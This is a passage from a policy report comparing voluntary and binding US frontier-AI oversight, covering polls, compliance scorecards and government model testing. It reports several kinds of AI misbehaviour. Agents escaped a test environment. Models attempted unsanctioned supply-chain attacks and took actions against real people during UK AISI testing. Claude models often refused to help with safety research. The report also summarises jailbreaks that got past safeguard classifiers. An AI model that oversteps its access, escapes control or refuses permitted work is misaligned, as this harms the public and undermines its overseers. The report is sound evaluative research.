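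Wiener had defended SB 1047 on similar grounds. But existing company practice can support either side. Someone who expects companies to continue it will think a law is unnecessary, while someone who expects them to stop when it becomes expensive will think the law adds little burden now and may matter a great deal later.

### Eight measures

The disagreements are easier to see measure by measure. The best guide to the voluntary-cooperation side is what the White House has proposed and signed. In March, it proposed broad preemption of state AI laws and no new regulator, and opposed "open-ended liability" for AI firms, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* noted that the proposal had no transparency or testing requirements for frontier developers and no whistleblower protections. The table marks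 some of these positions as unclear because omitting a measure is not the same as opposing it.

The administration has instead relied on voluntary arrangements. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) describes the August testing framework as voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report calling the September accord "nonbinding".

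The main supporters of binding duties are the sponsors of the three bills in Congress and groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the California law requires no outside verification and sets no minimum standard.

Supporters of laws built around partnership are harder to classify because they favour different models. Illinois went further than SB 53 (summarised in MultiState, 2025) when it passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors in 2026, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

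| Measure | Voluntary cooperation | Binding duties | Law built around partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Accepted only if voluntary, as in the August framework that CBS News describes | Accepted: the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies | Accepted: the EU's Code asks developers for samples from their tests |
| Published safety frameworks | Accepted only if voluntary: companies promised them at Seoul, but the Foundation for American Innovation found no transparency duty in the March proposal | Accepted, with the minimum standards that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants | Accepted: MultiState lists them among SB 53's duties |
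| Incident reporting | Unclear: the Foundation for American Innovation found no transparency duty in the March proposal | Accepted: the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required it | Accepted: MultiState lists it among SB 53's duties |
| Whistleblower protection | Unclear: the Foundation for American Innovation found none in the March proposal | Accepted: the three bills would leave stronger state laws, such as California's protection, in place | Accepted: the Foundation for American Innovation calls it a common feature of state AI laws |
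| External audit | Accepted only if voluntary, as in the accord that Political Wire covers | Accepted: the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on independent verification organisations | Divided: Illinois requires it, according to Capitol Releases, and Fathom would leave it optional |
| Power to block a release | Opposed: Trump's June order rules out using its frontier-model section to create a licence | Accepted: all three bills include it | Mostly left out: New York's new office can't reject a model as unsafe |
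| Liability | Opposed if "open-ended", as Mollenkamp reports | Divided: only the SAFE AI Act clearly adds a new rule | Divided: SB 53 adds none, and California's SB 813 of 2025 would have shielded certified developers |
| Preemption | Accepted: Mollenkamp reports that the White House wants it to be broad | Opposed: none of the three bills would override stronger state laws | Divided: the Foundation for American Innovation wants national disclosure rules, while the authors of the state laws defend state action |

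The two sides disagree most about the power to block a release. They are much closer on external audits. The White House and its critics both want developers to hire auditors, and they disagree mainly about whether a developer may refuse.

Some of the agreement shown in the table is only partial. For example, people who accept incident reporting may want reports about very different events. SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, which MultiState describes as incidents that injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the July FRONTIER Act had a broader definition.

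The White House's position on liability also weakens one argument for voluntary cooperation, that courts will make careless developers pay damages. How much depends on what "open-ended" means. A cap on damages would still leave developers liable for some damages, but a rule that protected them whenever a customer misused a model would remove much of their incentive to be careful.

Preemption affects most of the other measures. If Congress overrode California's and New York's laws without replacing them, it would remove their duties on safety frameworks, incidents and whistleblowers. The public would lose much less if Congress first wrote those duties into federal law, which would also give developers one set of rules. The Foundation for American Innovation is close to this second position. It welcomes the March proposal as a major step but wants Congress to standardise disclosure by frontier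 developers nationwide.

The wording of preemption matters too. According to Lawfare, the March proposal would not let states "regulate AI development". The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) warned in June that companies could exploit this kind of loophole by claiming that laws on chatbot safety, children's products or racial bias actually regulate model development.

Some supporters of binding law also seek voluntary commitments. In 2026, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked frontier developers for an agreement that third parties would verify. They wanted the companies to act at once while governments caught up, and stressed that the agreement would not replace legislation.

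### What opinion polls can and can't settle

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026, and asked whether "the government has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" on regulating AI. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% chose too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among Republicans, 58% chose too little.

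Someone who answers "too little" might want a public report on each model or a licence for every launch. They might be thinking about deepfakes or jobs rather than frontier models. People are less sure who should act. Annenberg asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure.

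The polling company Verasight asked about specific measures. It surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, with the question "To what extent do you support or oppose each of the following AI regulations?" The results in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) were lopsided:

| Measure, with Verasight's key wording | Support |
|---|---|
| A duty on AI companies to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their most powerful systems | 89% |
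| Review of those systems by "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | 89% |
| Federal "authority to block the release of an AI system" that is "found to pose a risk" | 80% |

These answers count against the claim that the public is content with voluntary promises. At least 58% of the sample must have supported all three measures, because the shares who rejected each one add up to only 42%, even if no one rejected more than one.

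That overlap is also why the poll can't show which measures people prefer. Respondents could support everything on the list without giving anything up, and the third item is worded as if someone has already found a risk. It doesn't specify who decides or how large the risk has to be, which is most of what Congress would argue about. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, only 49% chose the government, while 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure.

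Answers also depend on the alternative that pollsters offer. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, tested this directly in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), surveying 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. It found that 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules. Support for the same ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with safety rules. The respondents came from opt-in web panels, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

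The group's other questions address the dispute over voluntary oversight more directly. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. But support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question, and was lowest for federal national-security testing, the measure closest to what CAISI already does.

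Mentioning a drawback doesn't necessarily reduce support for regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The poll surveyed 1,202 adults in late September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Of those surveyed, 69% also agreed that staying ahead of China was important, and Claims Journal notes that it's unclear which goal people would choose if they had to pick one.

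The public may see voluntary and binding rules as compatible. In an earlier Gallup survey, majorities favoured both government regulation and company collaboration on shared rules, so a legislator who supported either approach could cite the survey accurately.

### The disagreements that evidence can help settle

The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how much danger the public should accept in return for faster progress. They also make different predictions about how companies and governments behave, and five of these predictions can be tested against evidence.

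1. **Whether companies keep their promises.** The useful cases are those in which keeping a promise would have delayed a launch or cost money. If companies usually kept their word in those cases, a law that made them follow their own safety frameworks would add little. Promises that cost nothing to keep are weak evidence for either side.

2. **Whether tests change anything.** If developers regularly fix, delay or restrict their models after bad results, the government has less need for a power to block releases. If they launch anyway, more testing without that power would mostly produce better-informed officials.

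3. **Whether failures come to light.** Investigators can compare the incidents that developers reported themselves with those that victims or journalists found first. The comparison is biased in the companies' favour, because nobody can count an incident that stayed secret. A few long-hidden incidents would therefore be stronger evidence for a reporting duty than many prompt disclosures would be against one.

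4. **Whether testers stay independent.** PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISI were asked to report informally to a White House office. Political pressure is a problem for voluntary testing, but it could do more damage under a licensing law, because the same officials could then approve a friendly company's model or hold up a critic's.

5. **Whether governments enforce laws at a tolerable cost.** An unenforced law may change companies' behaviour little more than a pledge does. A law that regulators enforce slowly could delay useful models. The relevant evidence is how often regulators investigate and fine companies, how much companies spend on compliance, and how long launches have to wait.

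## Do companies keep promises that nobody can enforce?

A company can keep a promise without changing what it does. Every developer wants customers to know what its new model can do, so a promise to publish the model's capabilities only commits it to something it would do anyway. Saying that a voluntary commitment "worked" can mean that the company did what it promised, that it did something it would not otherwise have done, or that its action made AI less dangerous. Most research on the subject measures only whether companies did what they promised, and relies mainly on what they have published about themselves.

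### The White House pledges of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the pledges in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledges' own wording. For instance, they split the promise to guard unreleased model weights into whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. A company got a point only if it had itself published good enough evidence by the end of 2024, so news reports and leaks did not count.

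The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Pledge | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half of the companies make no models that produce sound or images |
| Report on new models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations |
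| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources |
| Share information about dangers | 53% | All 16 joined a government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the government private access |
| Red-team new models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk that the pledge lists |
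| Use AI on society's greatest problems | 35% | No company met the part about helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Guard unreleased weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The top score is misleading because it includes automatic full marks for the eight companies that make no audio or visual models. The other eight still averaged 84%, higher than the companies' average on any other pledge. Without this pledge, the overall average would fall to about 47%.

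Wang and colleagues give two different averages for weight security, apparently because they score Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another. Companies score worst on weight security by either average, but this result is also the hardest to interpret, since a company has good reason not to reveal how it protects its weights to people who might steal them.

The same problem affects most of the scores. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have privately warned officials about a danger and still scored zero. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so promises about guarding weights hardly apply to them.

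Other scores may be too generous, because the evidence came from the companies themselves. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The pledges were also so vague that the two researchers who independently scored each answer disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. The whole team then settled the differences.

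An average of 53% therefore means that for nearly half of what companies promised, outsiders who searched hundreds of documents could not find enough evidence that they had done it. It doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. Asking the companies directly seems to give similar results. MIT Technology Review did so in 2024, and six of the first seven signatories replied. Wang and colleagues say its findings largely agree with theirs: companies had done more on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or letting outsiders report flaws.

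### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The main promise from the 2024 Seoul summit is easier to check, because each signatory had to publish a document by a fixed date. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), gives the deadline as February 10, 2025.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracked all 20 eventual signatories. An undated version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts them as follows:

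- Twelve had published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's was only a draft.
- Two had published something narrower. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

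xAI replaced its draft in August 2025, six months late. The companies without a framework were slower still. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 had yet to keep the promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, 2026, still found no framework from Mistral or from Z.ai, as Zhipu now calls itself. By then they were almost 16 months late, and they had paid no penalty except criticism.

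A company could also publish a framework that left out much of what it had promised. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signatories had failed to meet every part of the commitment. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Meta among them. METR still counts Meta as having published a framework, because it recorded whether a document existed rather than judging its contents as the Midas Project did.

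*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The Seoul signatories had never promised to meet the standards of those industries, so these scores do not measure how well they kept their promises.

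One criterion, defining how much risk a company would accept, does closely match the Seoul text, in which signatories promised to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. All 12 companies scored below 25% on it. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has exceeded its limit. Stelling and colleagues also found that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores.

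### The scorecards of 2026

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

There is reason for some caution about these grades. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders share the institute's concerns. Four of the companies did not answer its survey, so they may have missed out on marks for work they had not made public. One of them, Mistral, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

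The grades also measure the quality of a company's practices, not whether it kept its promises. DeepSeek, for example, received a failing grade though it had not signed the Seoul commitments. Where the index records whether a company has put its framework into practice, the evidence can be weak. The Future of Life Institute lists most of Anthropic's framework as fully implemented, based on Anthropic's own survey answer.

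Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. This finding is more useful because anyone can check it against the companies' documents.

### Three disputes over companies' own rules

Anthropic made the most prominent of these changes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. It now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its rivals do from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry.

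Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. One company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards planned for later levels, and the federal government had shown little interest in requiring them of everyone. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead. This resembles the two-firm example in which a careful company gives up testing because its rival skips it.

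Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already contained an escape clause, according to Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, which the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates to October 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Strictly speaking, then, Anthropic had no unconditional promise left to break in 2026. But many readers had thought the promise was unconditional, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments.

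Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a public report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. They also doubted that the company would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. That is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it implies that the old promise would probably have failed in the situation Anthropic wrote it for.

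Google DeepMind and xAI made smaller changes with less explanation. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI says only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind removed the names of the three internal councils that oversee its framework, and allowed itself to consider competitors' models when deciding whether a risk was acceptable. But it also widened the framework to cover manipulation and models that it uses internally.

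Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification from either company for its weaker wording. They acknowledge that a company might have learned that its first rules were badly designed, or changed its public text without changing its practice. But the Seoul commitments require signatories to explain such changes publicly. Anthropic gave up more but explained its changes at length, so on the narrow point of public explanation, the unexplained edits at xAI and Google DeepMind look more like a broken promise.

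OpenAI's dispute concerns missing parts of its safety reports. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53. In it, OpenAI says it will assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

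OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. It described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices match particular legal requirements. This answers part of the complaint, since OpenAI did test the models and publish results. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control, and the system cards for the new models have no section on it. OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test environment that same year. The company may have assessed the risk of loss of control in private, but outsiders had no way of knowing.

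Unlike Anthropic's pledge to pause, OpenAI's framework is a promise that California can enforce under SB 53.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Anthropic offers the most direct evidence that a voluntary promise changed a company's behaviour. It says that its policy required stronger safeguards before it could launch more capable models, which pushed it to build better classifiers for blocking questions about biological and chemical weapons. It switched these safeguards on in May 2025. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but its account is more believable because it admitted in the same announcement that other parts of the policy had failed. It also says that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so the example shows that a promise can direct a company's effort, but not that a company will keep its promise when doing so becomes very expensive.

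The timing of the Seoul frameworks also gives some support. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that several companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, before the summit, so the summit didn't prompt those. But more than half of the first 12 frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and a deadline in February of that year probably led some companies to publish sooner. The companies could also see that the European Union was preparing to require similar documents.

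Other comparisons suggest that signing mattered less than the kind of company that signed. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that joined the White House pledges in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The first group had only two more months to act, and the researchers suspect that its members were already doing more of what the pledges asked. In the 2026 index, Mistral, which signed at Seoul, scored lower than DeepSeek, which did not. The index's nine companies are too few for a proper comparison, but the result does not suggest that signing alone makes a company careful.

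OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the most expensive recent act of restraint, is also hard to credit to a promise. The company cited safety concerns and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision is evidence that companies don't always put speed first. But SB 53 had been in force for nine months, and the summer's hacking incidents had put OpenAI under public pressure. Its voluntary commitments may have influenced the decision, but it might have made the same choice without them.

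### Whether the promises made AI safer

There is very little evidence on whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain, partly because outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers follow them. None of the scorecards measures how many attacks or accidents a company prevented. A developer could get a high score for publishing tests that miss its model's most dangerous capabilities. It could also get a low score for security that is excellent but kept secret.

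Anthropic's experience shows why better scorecards would not be enough. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company that cannot tell how dangerous its model is will also struggle to show how much a safeguard has reduced the danger. Classifiers that block questions about weapons plausibly make an attack harder, which is a better reason for confidence than the existence of a framework. But that depends on how well the classifiers work, and checking whether the company kept its promises does not measure this.

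### What would settle the question

An outside auditor could check compliance that researchers cannot verify from public documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that an independent body check whether a developer follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42 have committed to such reviews, but Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic's covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company had written the required report on time without judging whether its safeguards worked.

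The auditor would also need one published standard for every company. Otherwise, a developer with ambitious rules might fail while one that had promised almost nothing passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised external audits of these frameworks exist. The audits promised under the White House accord may not fill this gap, because the accord contains no common standard.

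An auditor with access to internal records could start with the launches for which keeping a promise would have been expensive. The records would show when the company planned to release a model, when testing finished, who raised objections, and whether the date moved. If a company delayed a launch from March to May because its framework required another round of testing, that would be good evidence that the promise had changed its behaviour. The public could also learn if the company had instead shortened the testing to keep the March date.

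Showing that the company had also reduced the risk would take a different test. The same team of attackers could try to get dangerous help from a model before and after the company added a safeguard, and record how often they succeeded and how long it took.

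## What has joint testing found and changed?

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only about five public reports described them. Two covered joint tests with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in late 2024, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The other three covered Chinese models: several from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST has since listed work on three more Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It has listed no evaluation of a particular American model since 2024, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Most of what outsiders know about CAISI's tests of American models therefore comes from the companies that make them.

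### Flaws that companies fixed in 2025

The best-documented fixes date from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both described them on September 12 of that year.

| What the testers examined | Time and access | What they found | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: the security of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Early access to learn the design, then attacks on the released product | Two new flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites | Fixed both within one business day |
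| UK AISI: OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | May to August 2025, with unfinished safeguards and some protections switched off | More than a dozen weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks of the monitoring system | Repaired the product, enforced its policies better and retrained its classifiers |
| CAISI and UK AISI: the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Several early versions, with access before and after release | Several ways past the classifiers, some of them universal | Patched some weaknesses, improved detection, and redesigned its safeguards after one finding |

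The ChatGPT Agent case is good evidence that outside specialists can add to a company's own testing. According to OpenAI, CAISI's team first thought that other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker, but it kept working and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. The product was already on sale, so the test shortened customers' exposure to the flaws but didn't prevent it.

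UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in rounds, attacking a prototype and then attacking it again after OpenAI strengthened it. By the end, building a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Neither organization gave figures, and OpenAI was also running more than 5,000 hours of other tests on the safeguards, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from UK AISI's work.

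Anthropic's redesign may be the most valuable change, because it can block a whole family of attacks, rather than just one as a patch does. Anthropic also disclosed a problem it had not finished fixing. The government testers had built a system that automatically improved its own attacks, and it had recently produced an effective universal jailbreak. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that could produce such jailbreaks against the best-defended models.

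Anthropic has also built government knowledge directly into a product. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons stockpile, on a classifier that detects nuclear misuse. Anthropic has deployed the classifier on conversations with Claude and says early data suggest it works well.

The governments have confirmed these fixes only in general terms. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" at both companies, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details. The AI Security Institute did the same. The companies therefore chose which findings to describe and had little reason to include weaknesses they had decided not to fix. The fixes are real, but outsiders cannot calculate what share of the findings led to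 fixes.

Google has no comparable public case. UK AISI's blog lists a December 2025 research agreement with Google DeepMind, but no post about testing a particular Gemini model.

### What the British tests found in 2026

In 2026, UK AISI's public reports on American models mostly described what the models could do. In April it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and simulated multi-step attacks, and found a significant improvement on the simulations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish.

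Results like these can give defenders early warning, but they don't lead to a fix the way finding a security flaw does. A model that can find weaknesses in software is useful to the people who repair that software, so developers usually leave the ability in place and try to control who uses it.

UK AISI researchers also tested whether four models, including early versions of Claude, would sabotage AI safety research when nobody had told them to do harm. They confirmed no case of active sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research, according to a summary by Nexairi Mentis.

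The British results on GPT-6 Astra were less reassuring. When OpenAI released the model on September 3, 2026, it called Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). On September 28, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results can be true, since a model can behave better on ordinary work and worse when a hacking tool would help it finish. A customer who read only OpenAI's overview would have missed the second result, which UK AISI published 25 days after the launch.

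Testing has not made safeguards reliable. MLex (2025) reported that by December 2025 UK AISI had tested more than 30 models and found a way past the safeguards of every one, although doing so took 40 times as long as it once had. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce detailed plans for terrorist attacks. All four developers had testing agreements with CAISI by then. These failures are stronger evidence that the safeguards are weak than that the models are dangerous, because a plan that looks viable to an investigator can still add little to what a determined person could learn elsewhere.

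### No release is known to have stopped because of a test

No public document shows that a developer delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because of a result from CAISI or UK AISI. Three releases in 2026 were close enough to such a case to be worth checking.

The limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June comes closest to a case of joint testing changing a release. Axios reported that OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month beforehand. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, but does not mention a government test result. OpenAI's own tests had put the model below the company's "critical" level of cyber risk. The government supported a wider launch unless further testing raised concerns, so a bad result could have extended the restriction. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of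 its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by people during the preview.

The export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline apparently did not come from the joint tests, since Anthropic understood that someone had shared a jailbreak with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that officials worked with the company on Fable over the next two weeks. The model came back with stronger safeguards. This is the clearest case of a developer changing a model to satisfy the American government, and it happened under a legal order.

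OpenAI itself decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level. It said this required safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and it strengthened those safeguards before release.

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai chose on its own to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks so that security partners it had vetted could examine the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

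American tests may have changed launch plans without anyone announcing it. A company that delays a release has no duty to explain why, and it may prefer not to tell customers that government scientists found a problem. Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly say that the public record would miss such cases, but for the same reason they can't count them as successes.

### What testers can do without a partner

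CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are a useful comparison because they didn't require an agreement with the developers. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on computers it rented and gave it nine sets of tasks in five subjects: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the tasks before seeing any results. Some had never been public, so the model could not have learned their answers in training. CAISI then combined the results using a method from school testing, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from which students got which questions right. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)). The chance is one half when the two are equal, and rises as ability exceeds difficulty.

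DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 extra points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. Based on DeepSeek's own figures, the gap was about two months. The models scored similarly on public science and mathematics questions, but GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's hacking tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%. An independent tester can therefore correct a developer's claims about its own model without the developer's cooperation, and the public can check the reasoning. CAISI has not published an equivalent report that readers could use to check what OpenAI or Anthropic say about their newest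 models.

Politics partly explains this difference. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, as NIST noted in its first DeepSeek report. CAISI's job also includes promoting American AI, so a finding that Chinese models lag suits it. That is more a reason to examine its methods carefully, which it described in detail, than to reject the result. UK AISI found a smaller gap of four to seven months when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models on hacking alone.

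The joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that testers can do less without the developer as a partner. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16 but planned to publish the weights up to 11 days later, so the testers had to use a hosted version. That limited which tests they could run, and they based their overall score on a single set of 41 tasks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They published after a week and called the results preliminary.

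Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting it.

For the comparison, the testers used American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. A closed model's developer has to agree to this. With the safeguards on, the American lead would have appeared smaller than it was. Testers don't need the developer's agreement for an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can get around its safeguards, as NIST (2026) pointed out in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

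Partnership therefore adds most for closed models. It lets testers examine a model before its release, measure what it can do without its safeguards, and report problems to someone who can fix them. These benefits don't require the results to be secret or the partnership to be voluntary. A law could require the same access, though a developer compelled to cooperate might be slower to explain its system or build special versions for testers.

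### What a test can miss

A short test can easily miss rare behaviour. UK AISI discovered this by accident in 2026, when AI agents it was testing on a hacking challenge acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access on and some safety filters off. The institute believed no real harm had resulted.

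At that rate, a team that had time for only ten runs would have had about a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the behaviour had occurred in one run in a thousand, a test of 122 runs would have had an almost 90% chance of missing it. Once a model is on the market, customers may run it millions of times a day.

Test results depend on the amount of computing power used as well as the number of runs. To save money, testers normally limit how long an agent can work on a task. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising this limit changed how capable models appeared and how difficult a task they could solve. An attacker with a larger budget may therefore get more from a model than the testers did, and CAISI's budget is small.

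Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a perfect score can't show how much further a model's abilities go. In July 2026, the best models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks used for Kimi K3. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the same benchmark, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

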